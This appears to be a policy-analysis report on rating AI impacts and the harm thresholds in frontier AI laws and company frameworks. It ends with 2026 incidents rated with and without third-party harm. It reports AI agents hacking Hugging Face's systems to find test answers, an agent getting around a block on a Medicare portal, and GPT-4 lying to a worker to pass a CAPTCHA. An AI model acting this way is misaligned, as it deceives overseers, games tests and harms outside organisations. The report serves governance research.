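In their 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues name several kinds of harm that an assessment limited to one organisation can miss, drawing on work by Richard Mallah and the Future of Life Institute. The invoice fault is a correlation risk: it comes from similar decisions across many users or copies and may not show up in tests of one copy. Accumulated risk means small harms that build up into a major one. Accrued risk means a severe event that is unlikely in the short term but likely enough to matter over a longer period. With a 1% chance each year, for example, the chance of at least one such event in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰,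 or about 26%. They also name latent risks, which appear only with new uses or capabilities, and compounding risks, which appear only when something else also goes wrong.

Shared suppliers make correlated losses more plausible. World Internet Conference cites a finding by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that a small number of companies supply most of the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI. If banks rely on these companies for core activities, one outage could hit many banks at once. The harm to the public depends on how many banks use the same supplier, which a bank's rating of its own dependence does not measure.

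The same applies to harm that isn't financial. If one employer's screening software unfairly rejects an applicant, the harm looks limited because the applicant can apply elsewhere. But if most employers in the trade use the same model, the applicant may get the same rejection everywhere and lose the career, even though each employer turned down only one candidate.

Total harm across deployments has to be added up by someone who can see all of them. When customers reach a model through the developer's own service, the developer can do this, and its rating of the model should include a row for the total. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody has a full list of who is deploying it, and the developer could only estimate the total.

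### When every system lands at the top

Barrett and colleagues' 2022 guidance shows how a scale can run out of levels. They keep NIST's five levels but add to "high" a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. One factor is the potential for many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one, which they illustrate with cutting-edge language models and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. By this test, every frontier system has a reason to be rated high. So does one of their named examples, BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that cannot hold a conversation. A system with several such factors could reach "very high", the top level.

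This was reasonable given their aim, which was partly to help organisations find the few AI systems that need an in-depth assessment. But a developer that already knows its system is one of those few learns nothing from the rating. If it gave every frontier deployment the strongest safeguards, which may be right for some models, it would protect a meeting summariser as heavily as an agent that hunts for security holes. Impact levels are supposed to prevent that waste. Staff who see "very high" on every form will also stop taking the rating seriously.

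Adding steps at the top of the scale is the most obvious reply, but it would make rating harder and would do little to distinguish models with the same worst case. A scale could have separate levels for 1 to 9 deaths, 10 to 99, 100 to 999, 1,000 to 9,999 and 10,000 or more, which would put one death and 10,000 deaths four steps apart. Some AI laws already contain numerical thresholds that could mark such steps. Assessors would then have to estimate, to within a factor of ten, the deaths from events that have never happened. And if several models could plausibly help someone start an epidemic, they would all move to the new top level.

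Another reply is to keep a separate row for each affected party and not collapse the rows into one level. Suppose that the same model has these three deployments:

| Deployment | Deploying body | Individuals | Other organisations | Nation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises minutes, read-only | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Orders medicines for a hospital group | Moderate | High | Moderate | Low |
| Tests software security, with internet access | Low | Moderate | High | High |

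The ratings are illustrative. Under the high-water mark, the last two deployments are both rated high. The separate rows show that the ordering agent most needs a pharmacist to check its orders, whereas the security agent most needs a barrier between it and other people's networks. They also show that the security agent poses little danger to the company that runs it, which is a good reason not to let that company count only its own losses. The weakness of separate rows is that managers like a single number, so someone will probably take the maximum anyway.

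Rating deployments by their tools and access, as *Recursive Governance* does, can give different ratings to deployments of the same model. Checking what an agent has access to is much easier than predicting a catastrophe. The method also rewards deploying bodies for removing tools they don't need, because doing so lowers their rating. But it underrates harm done through text alone, such as advice on growing a pathogen, which a model can give without any tools. Counting tools can also mislead, since one unrestricted command line may be more dangerous than ten read-only databases, though giving more dangerous tools heavier weights helps.

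These replies are compatible. A workable scheme would likely distinguish deployments by access, use rows to match safeguards to victims, and add steps only for models that could plausibly contribute to mass deaths. In the 2025 Berkeley profile, Barrett and colleagues suggest that when a model may have unknown abilities, developers leave a margin of safety between its worst plausible failure and the level of risk they consider unacceptable, as engineers do in other fields.

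### Counting only what the model adds

A criminal who uses a model to write a phishing email still has to send it, whereas a payroll system failure can leave workers unpaid without anyone making a further decision. An assessor who counted every harm that any user could commit with a tool's help would have to rate search engines and word processors high, but excluding all such harm because the user is to blame would ignore misuse completely.

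The usual way out is to count the difference that the model makes. NIST's list of 12 AI risks, as Kressel and colleagues reproduce it, already points this way. Six of the 12 refer to "eased" access or production or to "lowered" barriers, including the ones on weapons, hacking and abusive images. These are comparisons with a world in which the model is not available. In symbols, if H₁ is the harm with the model and H₀ the harm without it, the model adds

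ΔH = H₁ − H₀

Suppose 1,000 people each attempt a $10,000 fraud, and the model raises the number who succeed from 20 to 50. The total harm is then $500,000, but $200,000 of that would have happened anyway, so the model adds $300,000.

Subtracting the harm possible without the model from the harm possible with it works for common harms but fails for catastrophes, because impact categorisation leaves out likelihood. Suppose ten expert groups could already make a weapon that kills 10,000 people, and a model enables another 1,000 people to make one. The worst single attack kills 10,000 either way, so the subtraction gives zero, even though an attack has become far more likely.

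The assessor needs a different rule for such cases, which is to ask whether the model would let anyone carry out the attack who could not realistically have done so otherwise. If so, the full 10,000 deaths count, because the model makes the attack possible for those people. If the model only saves an expert an afternoon of work, the harm doesn't count towards its level. This makes the rating depend a little on likelihood again, but there seems to be no way to judge assistance without it.

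The answer also depends on what "without the model" means. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because criminals would switch to another. If all five use this argument, every model is rated as adding no harm, although together they added all of it. This is the same as the invoice problem, but with developers in place of deploying bodies. A better baseline is what people could do with search engines, textbooks and ordinary software before models of this class existed. This baseline is hard on a small developer that arrives late with nothing new, but the level is meant for choosing safeguards rather than assigning blame.

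To estimate the difference, a developer can give the same task to two similar groups of volunteers, one with the model and ordinary web access and the other with web access only. How well the result applies to real attackers depends on how closely the volunteers resemble them, and real attackers may be more skilled and will be more patient. The developer should also run the test with the model's safeguards off, because the developer is supposed to use the level to decide which safeguards the model needs.

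The World Internet Conference notes that the ability to find software vulnerabilities can help people who repair them as well as people who exploit them. This benefit belongs in the decision on whether to deploy a model. The attacks a model prevents should not be subtracted from those it enables when setting the impact level, because a patched server at one company does nothing for another company's customers whose data was stolen.

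When the agent itself decides to do something harmful, none of the harm needs to be subtracted, because no one else's choice comes in between. Deception is a mixed case because the deceived person also makes a choice. In the 2025 profile, Barrett and colleagues describe a test in which an early version of GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved a puzzle for it that was meant to keep out robots. Testers had given it the goal of gaining power but had not specifically told it to lie. The worker chose to help based on false information, so that choice is no reason to subtract any of the harm that follows.

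### The Berkeley profile and the NIST scale underneath it

The 2025 Berkeley profile is one of the most detailed attempts to apply a wide scope of impact to general-purpose AI. Barrett and colleagues wrote it mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. It supplements NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and uses the same numbering. That framework is voluntary guidance, separate from FIPS 199 and SP 800-30. The profile's sections on impact are Map 1.1, which covers identifying impacts, and Map 5.1, which covers judging their size.

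Under Map 1.1, developers list the foreseeable uses and misuses of a model and then its possible effects on each party:

- the organisation's own operations, reputation and assets
- other organisations
- individuals, including their health, safety, well-being and fundamental rights
- groups, especially those that are vulnerable to disproportionate harm
- society, including critical infrastructure, economic and national security, democratic institutions, quality of life and the environment

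Groups are the main addition to NIST's longer list of parties. A model that is slightly worse at understanding one dialect may do each speaker little harm, so an assessor who considers people one at a time could miss the harm to the group. For individuals, the profile has questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as how an AI system could affect the right to decent work, privacy or peaceful assembly. These specific questions are more useful to an assessor than an instruction to consider individuals.

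Under Map 5.1, developers consider how large an impact could be and not only how likely it is, particularly if it would be irreversible or catastrophic. The profile lists factors that could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic harm. Those for deployed models are:

- correlated bias across many people or a large part of a group
- damage to social trust or democratic processes
- correlated failures in several high-stakes fields, such as critical infrastructure
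- high-impact misuse, including for cyber, biological or other weapons
- goals that the developer specified badly or that the model generalised wrongly
- the ability to cause physical harm directly, for example through robots
- disruption of jobs and the wider economy

Other factors apply to frontier models during development as well as deployment. They include a model's ability to manipulate or deceive people, its ability to improve itself recursively, and its agency, which means choosing actions in pursuit of a goal.

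The factors cover much of what FIPS 199 leaves out. Misuse and badly specified goals are harms from a system that works as built, and correlated bias and failures are harms that a single organisation cannot see. But the profile has no method for turning factors into an impact level. Barrett and colleagues write that impact would typically be greater when more factors are present, especially if they interact, and that a future version may include a scoring system. For now, an assessor who finds four factors in one model and two in another can say that the first is probably worse, but not by how much. Even that judgement is doubtful if the second model's two factors are a bioweapons risk and a capacity for deception.

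For impact levels, the profile refers developers to the scale in the 2022 guidance or to its own list of factors. Barrett and colleagues state that the 2022 scale follows the table of levels in NIST's SP 800-30, with two changes. They replaced "Nation" with "Nation or society as a whole", and they added the list of factors for society under the high level. For the kinds of impact, they took the phrase about damage to a critical infrastructure sector from SP 800-30 and the phrase about democratic institutions and quality of life from a NIST report on privacy.

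The scale therefore has the same weakness as NIST's. A severe effect can fall on society as a whole, but none of the examples of "severe" mentions society. A developer that used the 2022 scale for the invoice fault would find correlated failure among the factors, but would still have no measure for deciding whether $1.5 billion across 30,000 firms is serious or severe. Barrett and colleagues do allow organisations to use quantitative estimates and thresholds instead, which is probably the better option for harm to the public.

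For consistency, they also kept NIST's description of a moderate effect as "serious" or "significant". They recommended that NIST consider different words, because these sound closer to high than to low.

Part of their argument for counting harm to society is that large harms can also hurt the organisation, through its reputation, sales or legal liabilities. This is a poor basis for deciding which harms to count, though it may persuade a board. A company that makes one of five similar models may lose nothing if nobody can trace its part in a fraud. They give sounder advice when they tell assessors not to ignore a scenario merely because its size or probability cannot yet be measured.

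### A different way to sort the harm

The World Internet Conference's report groups harms by kind, not by who suffers them, into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, long-term social effects such as those on jobs and education, and catastrophic risks. According to the report, the first three already do substantial or increasing harm. It rates the potential consequences of catastrophic risks as severe, but the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert opinion.

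They then place each situation on two dimensions. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time there is to intervene. Potential consequences depend on the reach, duration and reversibility of the harm. The combinations lead to four responses:

| | Limited consequences | Wide or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Less urgent | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |
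| Urgent | Rapid response to contain the harm | Testing and safeguards before deployment |

The report is more a plan for setting priorities than a method for impact categorisation. It has no numerical thresholds for either dimension, and it assesses whole classes of risk rather than a particular company's agent. Urgency also includes how often harm happens, which impact categorisation deliberately leaves out. A new agent with no record of harm could look less urgent than it should, although the report does give weight to how little time there may be to intervene.

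Reach, duration and reversibility, however, would improve the Berkeley approach, because an assessor can use them to rate harm to outsiders without knowing the deploying body's primary functions. When the hospital group's agent buys up the region's stock of a medicine, the reach is the neighbouring hospital and its patients, and the duration is the few days until a new delivery arrives. The hospital can rebook the operations it postponed, but if a patient dies for lack of the medicine, the harm is irreversible and the rating should be high even though the shortage was local and brief.

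## The harm thresholds in frontier AI laws and company frameworks

Laws and company frameworks for frontier AI already count harm to outsiders, but mostly only extreme harm. They use harm thresholds, which are stated quantities of harm, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, above which the law or framework applies. A threshold only separates the harms that count from those that don't, whereas a scale of impact levels sorts harms by size. Most current thresholds are so high that an AI system could ruin an outside organisation without coming near them.

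### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. Those companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

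The definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has three tests. A risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must meet all three:

- Amount: the model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
- Event: all of this harm would come from a single incident.
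- Conduct: the model would be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The definition covers a wide range of harm. Victims need not be customers or Californians, and property can be intangible. Harm from developing, storing or using a model is included, so harm from an agent that escapes during internal deployment can count. But the threshold is high, and legislators seem to have set it by judgement. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives a threshold of more than 100 people, with the same $1 billion. A later Assembly analysis gives the figure of 50 that became law.

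The law also has three exclusions. The first covers information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This counts only what the model adds, and it is well drafted because a developer cannot excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, so the loss of a foreign ministry's network to a lawful US operation would presumably not count, however great the damage. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

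The conduct test excludes more harms than the numerical thresholds do. In the earlier example, an invoice-processing model misread a date format and cost 30,000 firms a combined $1.5 billion. Even if a court treated this as a loss of property in a single incident, the fault would not be a catastrophic risk, however large the loss, because misreading a date is not on the list of conduct.

SB 53 has a second, lower threshold for reporting. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of incident count. The first two require only one bodily injury, resulting either from a loss of control over the model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk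 that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injures nobody and costs a company $20 million would usually fall outside all four. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office only has to review developers' reports.

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same exclusions as California's law. New York allows only 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident, and its financial regulator has broad power to write further rules. The act takes effect on 1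 January 2027, though both states' laws could face a federal challenge. Neither law applies to companies that only use or build on other developers' models, so a hospital group that deploys an agent has no duties under them.

### The two EU definitions

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk and serious incident separately. A systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the models.

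This definition covers more kinds of harm than California's, including harm to rights and to society, and does not list specific conduct. The invoice fault could qualify, since it spread from one model to 30,000 firms. But the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of money, so a developer and a regulator could easily disagree on what is "significant". Harm to one hospital would probably not qualify unless the same harm could happen to many others.

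A serious incident is much smaller. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to regulators, and a single death is enough to require a report. In California, a single death generally triggers a report only if there was also a loss of control or a breach involving the weights. The EU's threshold for reporting incidents is therefore low, although its threshold for applying the strictest rules to a model is high.

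### The companies' own definitions

Company frameworks describe what a developer will do when a model becomes capable of causing great harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's for people and 200 times for money. The top impact level on the former UK government's scale began at £10 billion of economic damage, less than a tenth of the $200 billion assumed for OpenAI.

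OpenAI applies four other criteria before it tracks a capability closely. There must be a plausible route from the capability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability with evaluations that closely track the potential for harm. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in that way, or at that scale or cost, with tools such as those available in 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three capabilities currently meet these criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

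OpenAI then rates each tracked capability against two levels, High and Critical. These resemble impact levels but measure what a model can do. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical model opens a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm is the minimum for both levels, so a hospital would learn little from the rating about how badly a High model could hurt it.

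Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. OpenAI used it to rate a new model, Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published two weeks after the Axios report. OpenAI was still using that rating in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

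Besides the threshold in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a much lower one, influenced by regulators, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document explains how the company meets the Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the EU AI Act. It defines systemic risk as including a risk of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property loss in a single incident. Unlike the Californian law, it does not mention serious injuries, although the word "including" means they could still count. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

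Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, described a catastrophe on a similar scale to OpenAI's severe harm. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that the model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since, so these figures may not reflect its current commitments. Later versions have relied on capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make weapons that could kill many people.

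Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets capability thresholds. The September 2025 version covers models that could lead to additional harm at a "severe" scale, including through manipulation, but does not quantify "severe".

| Text | Whose harm counts | How much | Over what event | Main harms left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Anyone who is hurt or loses property | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property | A single incident involving listed conduct | Ordinary faults, manipulation, many small incidents |
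| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | The public, society and the EU market | "Significant", with no number | Anything that can spread at scale | Harm that stays with one victim |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Individuals, critical infrastructure, property owners, the environment | One death, or other "serious" harm | One incident or malfunction | Most political and diplomatic harm |
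| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | People and the economy | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Immediate or irremediable harm from a tracked capability | Manipulation, harm that builds slowly and can be remedied |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | People, property owners and democratic processes | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in property | A single incident, for the stated figures | Ordinary faults |
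| Anthropic, 2023 policy | People and the economy | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | Devastation directly caused by the model | Harm that would have happened anyway |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | People and society | "Severe", with no number | Harm from a listed capability | Harm from any other capability |

### A hospital, a software project and a ministry

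Suppose a criminal uses an agent to shut down a hospital's records for two weeks. Two patients die after ambulances take them to a hospital further away, and the attacked hospital loses $40 million. This would be high on NIST's scale and level 5 of 6 on the former UK scale.

To exceed California's threshold, the same attack would have to hit 26 similar hospitals in a single incident:

- deaths: 26 × 2 = 52
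- losses: 26 × $40 million = $1.04 billion

At two deaths per hospital, an attack would have to hit 1,000 hospitals to reach OpenAI's threshold of at least 2,000 deaths. If the attacker hit 26 hospitals one at a time over a year, the 52 deaths might not meet even California's threshold, because SB 53 does not define an incident. If the attacker hit one hospital and kept control of the agent throughout, California would arguably not require a report of the two deaths, but the EU would treat them as a serious incident.

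The damage to a software project can fall even further below the monetary threshold. Many companies rely on free code that a few volunteers maintain. If an agent broke into such a project and planted a back door, users might abandon it and the volunteers might give up. The project has almost no revenue, so its own property loss might be $100,000, or 0.01% of California's threshold. Its users could lose far more, but only if someone exploited the back door, and their losses would be hard to attribute to the original break-in.

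For a ministry, the problem is the kind of harm. If an agent copies a small country's confidential papers during a trade negotiation, nobody is injured and the papers are still there. But the ministry may lose the negotiation and the trust of its allies, which NIST's longer list of harms covers as damage to a country's standing. A threshold measured in deaths and dollars of property is poorly suited to counting this harm. Lowering it to one death and $1 million would cover the hospital but probably not the ministry.

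### The case for high thresholds

OpenAI sets a high threshold because it wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and it says that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms. The concern is reasonable for a company with so many users. If a service had 500 million users and one in a million suffered some loss each day, its staff would have 500 cases a day to examine. A team responsible for both these cases and preventing an epidemic could spend most of its time on the small losses.

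High thresholds are also easier to apply when they include numbers, and many of the older scales don't. It is hard to estimate whether an attack could kill more than 50 people, but the assessor and a critic are at least arguing about the same quantity. The EU's definitions are broader but lose much of this advantage.

Another reason is the burden on companies. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to learn about serious risks from the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. New York's governor said the first version of the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations that were not specific enough.

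A high threshold can also protect victims whose losses fall below it. To stop criminals from using a model against a power grid, a developer may watch for suspicious accounts, restrict the most capable version to vetted customers and train the model to refuse requests for attack code. These measures also make it harder to attack a single hospital. This is probably the best argument for keeping the thresholds as they are, because the hospital gets much of the protection without anyone having to rate its losses.

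### The case against

The incidental protection from these safeguards is uneven. It works for deliberate attacks, where a small crime and a large one need the same help from the model. It does little about the invoice fault or the agent that bought up a region's medicine, because refusing dangerous requests does not prevent either. It also does less when an agent acts on its own during internal deployment. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against this once a model reaches High in cybersecurity and many people in the company use it. But the framework warns only that a model could bypass OpenAI's monitoring and weaken the company's ability to manage other risks. It does not mention the outside organisation whose systems the model might enter.

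The burden argument is also weaker than it looks. California already spares small companies through its thresholds for computing power and revenue. Lowering the harm threshold would add no duties for a company that falls outside the law altogether. It would add work for a few very large developers, which are better able to handle it, and for the state office that reads their reports.

High thresholds also reduce what governments learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in bad policies and late ones may leave the public exposed. According to the paper, SB 53 is supposed to ease this by making companies disclose evidence about risks, and laws in New York and Illinois have followed a similar approach. The paper also says California needs to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. If the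 law requires few reports until people are hurt or losses reach $1 billion, much of the useful evidence will stay inside the companies. Governments need evidence from smaller incidents because they can't safely wait for several catastrophes to learn from.

A government can set different thresholds for different duties. It could reserve expensive duties, such as outside testing before release, for models that could kill many people, and still require a short report when an agent breaks into one hospital. The EU's two definitions work roughly this way. California could do the same for financial harm by lowering only the reporting threshold, though this would probably need new legislation. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

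### Scoring the frameworks

A company that writes its own threshold also decides how to judge whether a model could reach it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

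All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already identified, since they mainly worked from fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. A company that doesn't look for new kinds of harm is unlikely to identify the third parties those harms would affect.

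Outside validation matters most for a company's risk models, which trace how a capability leads to harm and so determine which victims the company considers. If a cyberattack model ends when the power grid fails, the company won't count the home dialysis patients harmed by the outage. Stelling and colleagues included risk modelling in their risk identification score, which had a median of 16%. They also found little independent oversight of safety decisions. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

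Outside validation of threat models is optional at OpenAI. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own leaders, reviews and approves the models. OpenAI takes feedback from academics, independent experts and governments "where appropriate", and the company decides when that is. California's law requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require an outsider to check whether a risk model has left anyone out.

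The scores cover only what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and that they looked for the presence of commitments without rating their quality. Some companies have revised their frameworks since. The low scores on risk tolerance are still easy to believe, because anyone can check whether a framework puts a number on "severe".

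### Risks without an owner

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, with its own scale from low to critical. At the critical level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

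OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, and that it would handle the problem through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Still, the definition of severe harm makes OpenAI's conclusion hard to avoid, because a false story that swings an election may kill nobody directly, and nobody can put a credible price on the result.

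In May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework brought back the category as "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It has set out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release.

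*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), a Future of Being Human preprint by risk researcher Andrew Maynard, draws on this history. Maynard rewrote it from a draft made with an Anthropic model. It compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard calls a risk an orphan when it matters to society but companies' risk management leaves it unaddressed. His term for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it is the "safety differential". His main example is harmful manipulation, which companies describe fluently where the law requires it but leave out of most of their voluntary frameworks.

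Maynard identifies four filters that a risk usually has to pass to stay in a company's framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. OpenAI lists the first two among its published criteria, so they are easy to confirm in its case. The other two are harder to confirm from public documents. A company might drop a risk because managing it would help a competitor, or because its staff thought other risks were worse, and the published framework could look the same in both cases.

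He credits regulators in California and the EU with manipulation's return. The European rules are probably the main cause, as California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation. Regulators can also leave risks out. A developer that used only California's list of conduct would have no more reason to assess election interference than one that used only OpenAI's list of tracked capabilities.

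The hospital's loss is measurable but not severe enough to meet the thresholds, the software project's is financially small, and the ministry's is hard to measure. Maynard would define risk as a threat to something that people value, which could include the volunteers' reputation for safe code or the ministry's standing with its allies. This definition would give an assessor a reason to record such losses, but the assessor would still need to find out what the people affected value and how much of it they could tolerate losing.

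## Incidents of 2026 rated with and without harm to third parties

In 2026, AI agents broke into outsiders' systems, or tried to, in at least four episodes. Three happened during tests of hacking skills and the fourth during ordinary web research. The known harm was small, but most of it fell on people and organisations that had no part in the deployment, so the episodes are a fair test of whether counting harm to third parties changes a rating.

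Each event gets two ratings on the SP 800-30 scale, from very low to very high. The first counts harm to the deploying body alone and the second counts harm to everyone. The ratings are this reference's own, not those of NIST, the companies or any government. They cover known harm, including the work of investigating and repairing it, but leave out damage to the deploying body's reputation, which NIST would count. This omission affects the results, and the Medicare case shows why it is defensible.

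### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and then systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the models had taken over four and a half days.

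Hugging Face had to trace those actions, revoke credentials and write a technical post-mortem. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that outside forensic specialists helped. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

OpenAI did not warn Hugging Face in time to help. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructed the order of events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. He writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and only then found out that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July.

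Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also reached third-party environments besides Hugging Face's, and Dubach mentions limited use of four accounts on outside services. In late July, OpenAI was still working with the security firm CrowdStrike to confirm what had happened to these other parties. Harm to them belongs in the wider rating, but members of the public cannot rate it without knowing who they are and what they lost.

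The independent evidence is mostly about the agents, not their victims. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three worked there for a total of six days and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at that week, but Axios reported warning signs from weeks before.

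Counting only harm to OpenAI, the event rates moderate, which NIST describes as a serious effect. Agents had compromised part of the company's research infrastructure, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a long plan for hardening it. The rating is also moderate when counting harm to all parties. Having an intruder in its production systems for several days was serious for Hugging Face, but there is no sign that it lost a primary function or suffered major damage, which are NIST's examples of a high impact.

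The best-known incident of the year gets the same level whether or not harm to third parties is counted. The agents attacked their own company's systems on the way to an outsider's, so harm to the company happened to be a decent proxy for harm to the outsider.

### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent also got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia runs the portal, mainly for researchers who want aggregate figures. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. When the portal blocked the agent from some information, the agent found another way in.

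In the email that eventually told the agency, OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. They had found no evidence that it accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew up a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. In Australian time, the main dates are:

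| Date | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |

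Some accounts date the access to 18 June, 84 days before OpenAI's email, but it was already 19 June in Australia.

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. The agency's analysts then worked overnight, called in penetration testers and tightened the system's security. The minister responsible asked for the data to be moved to a newer platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government also set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

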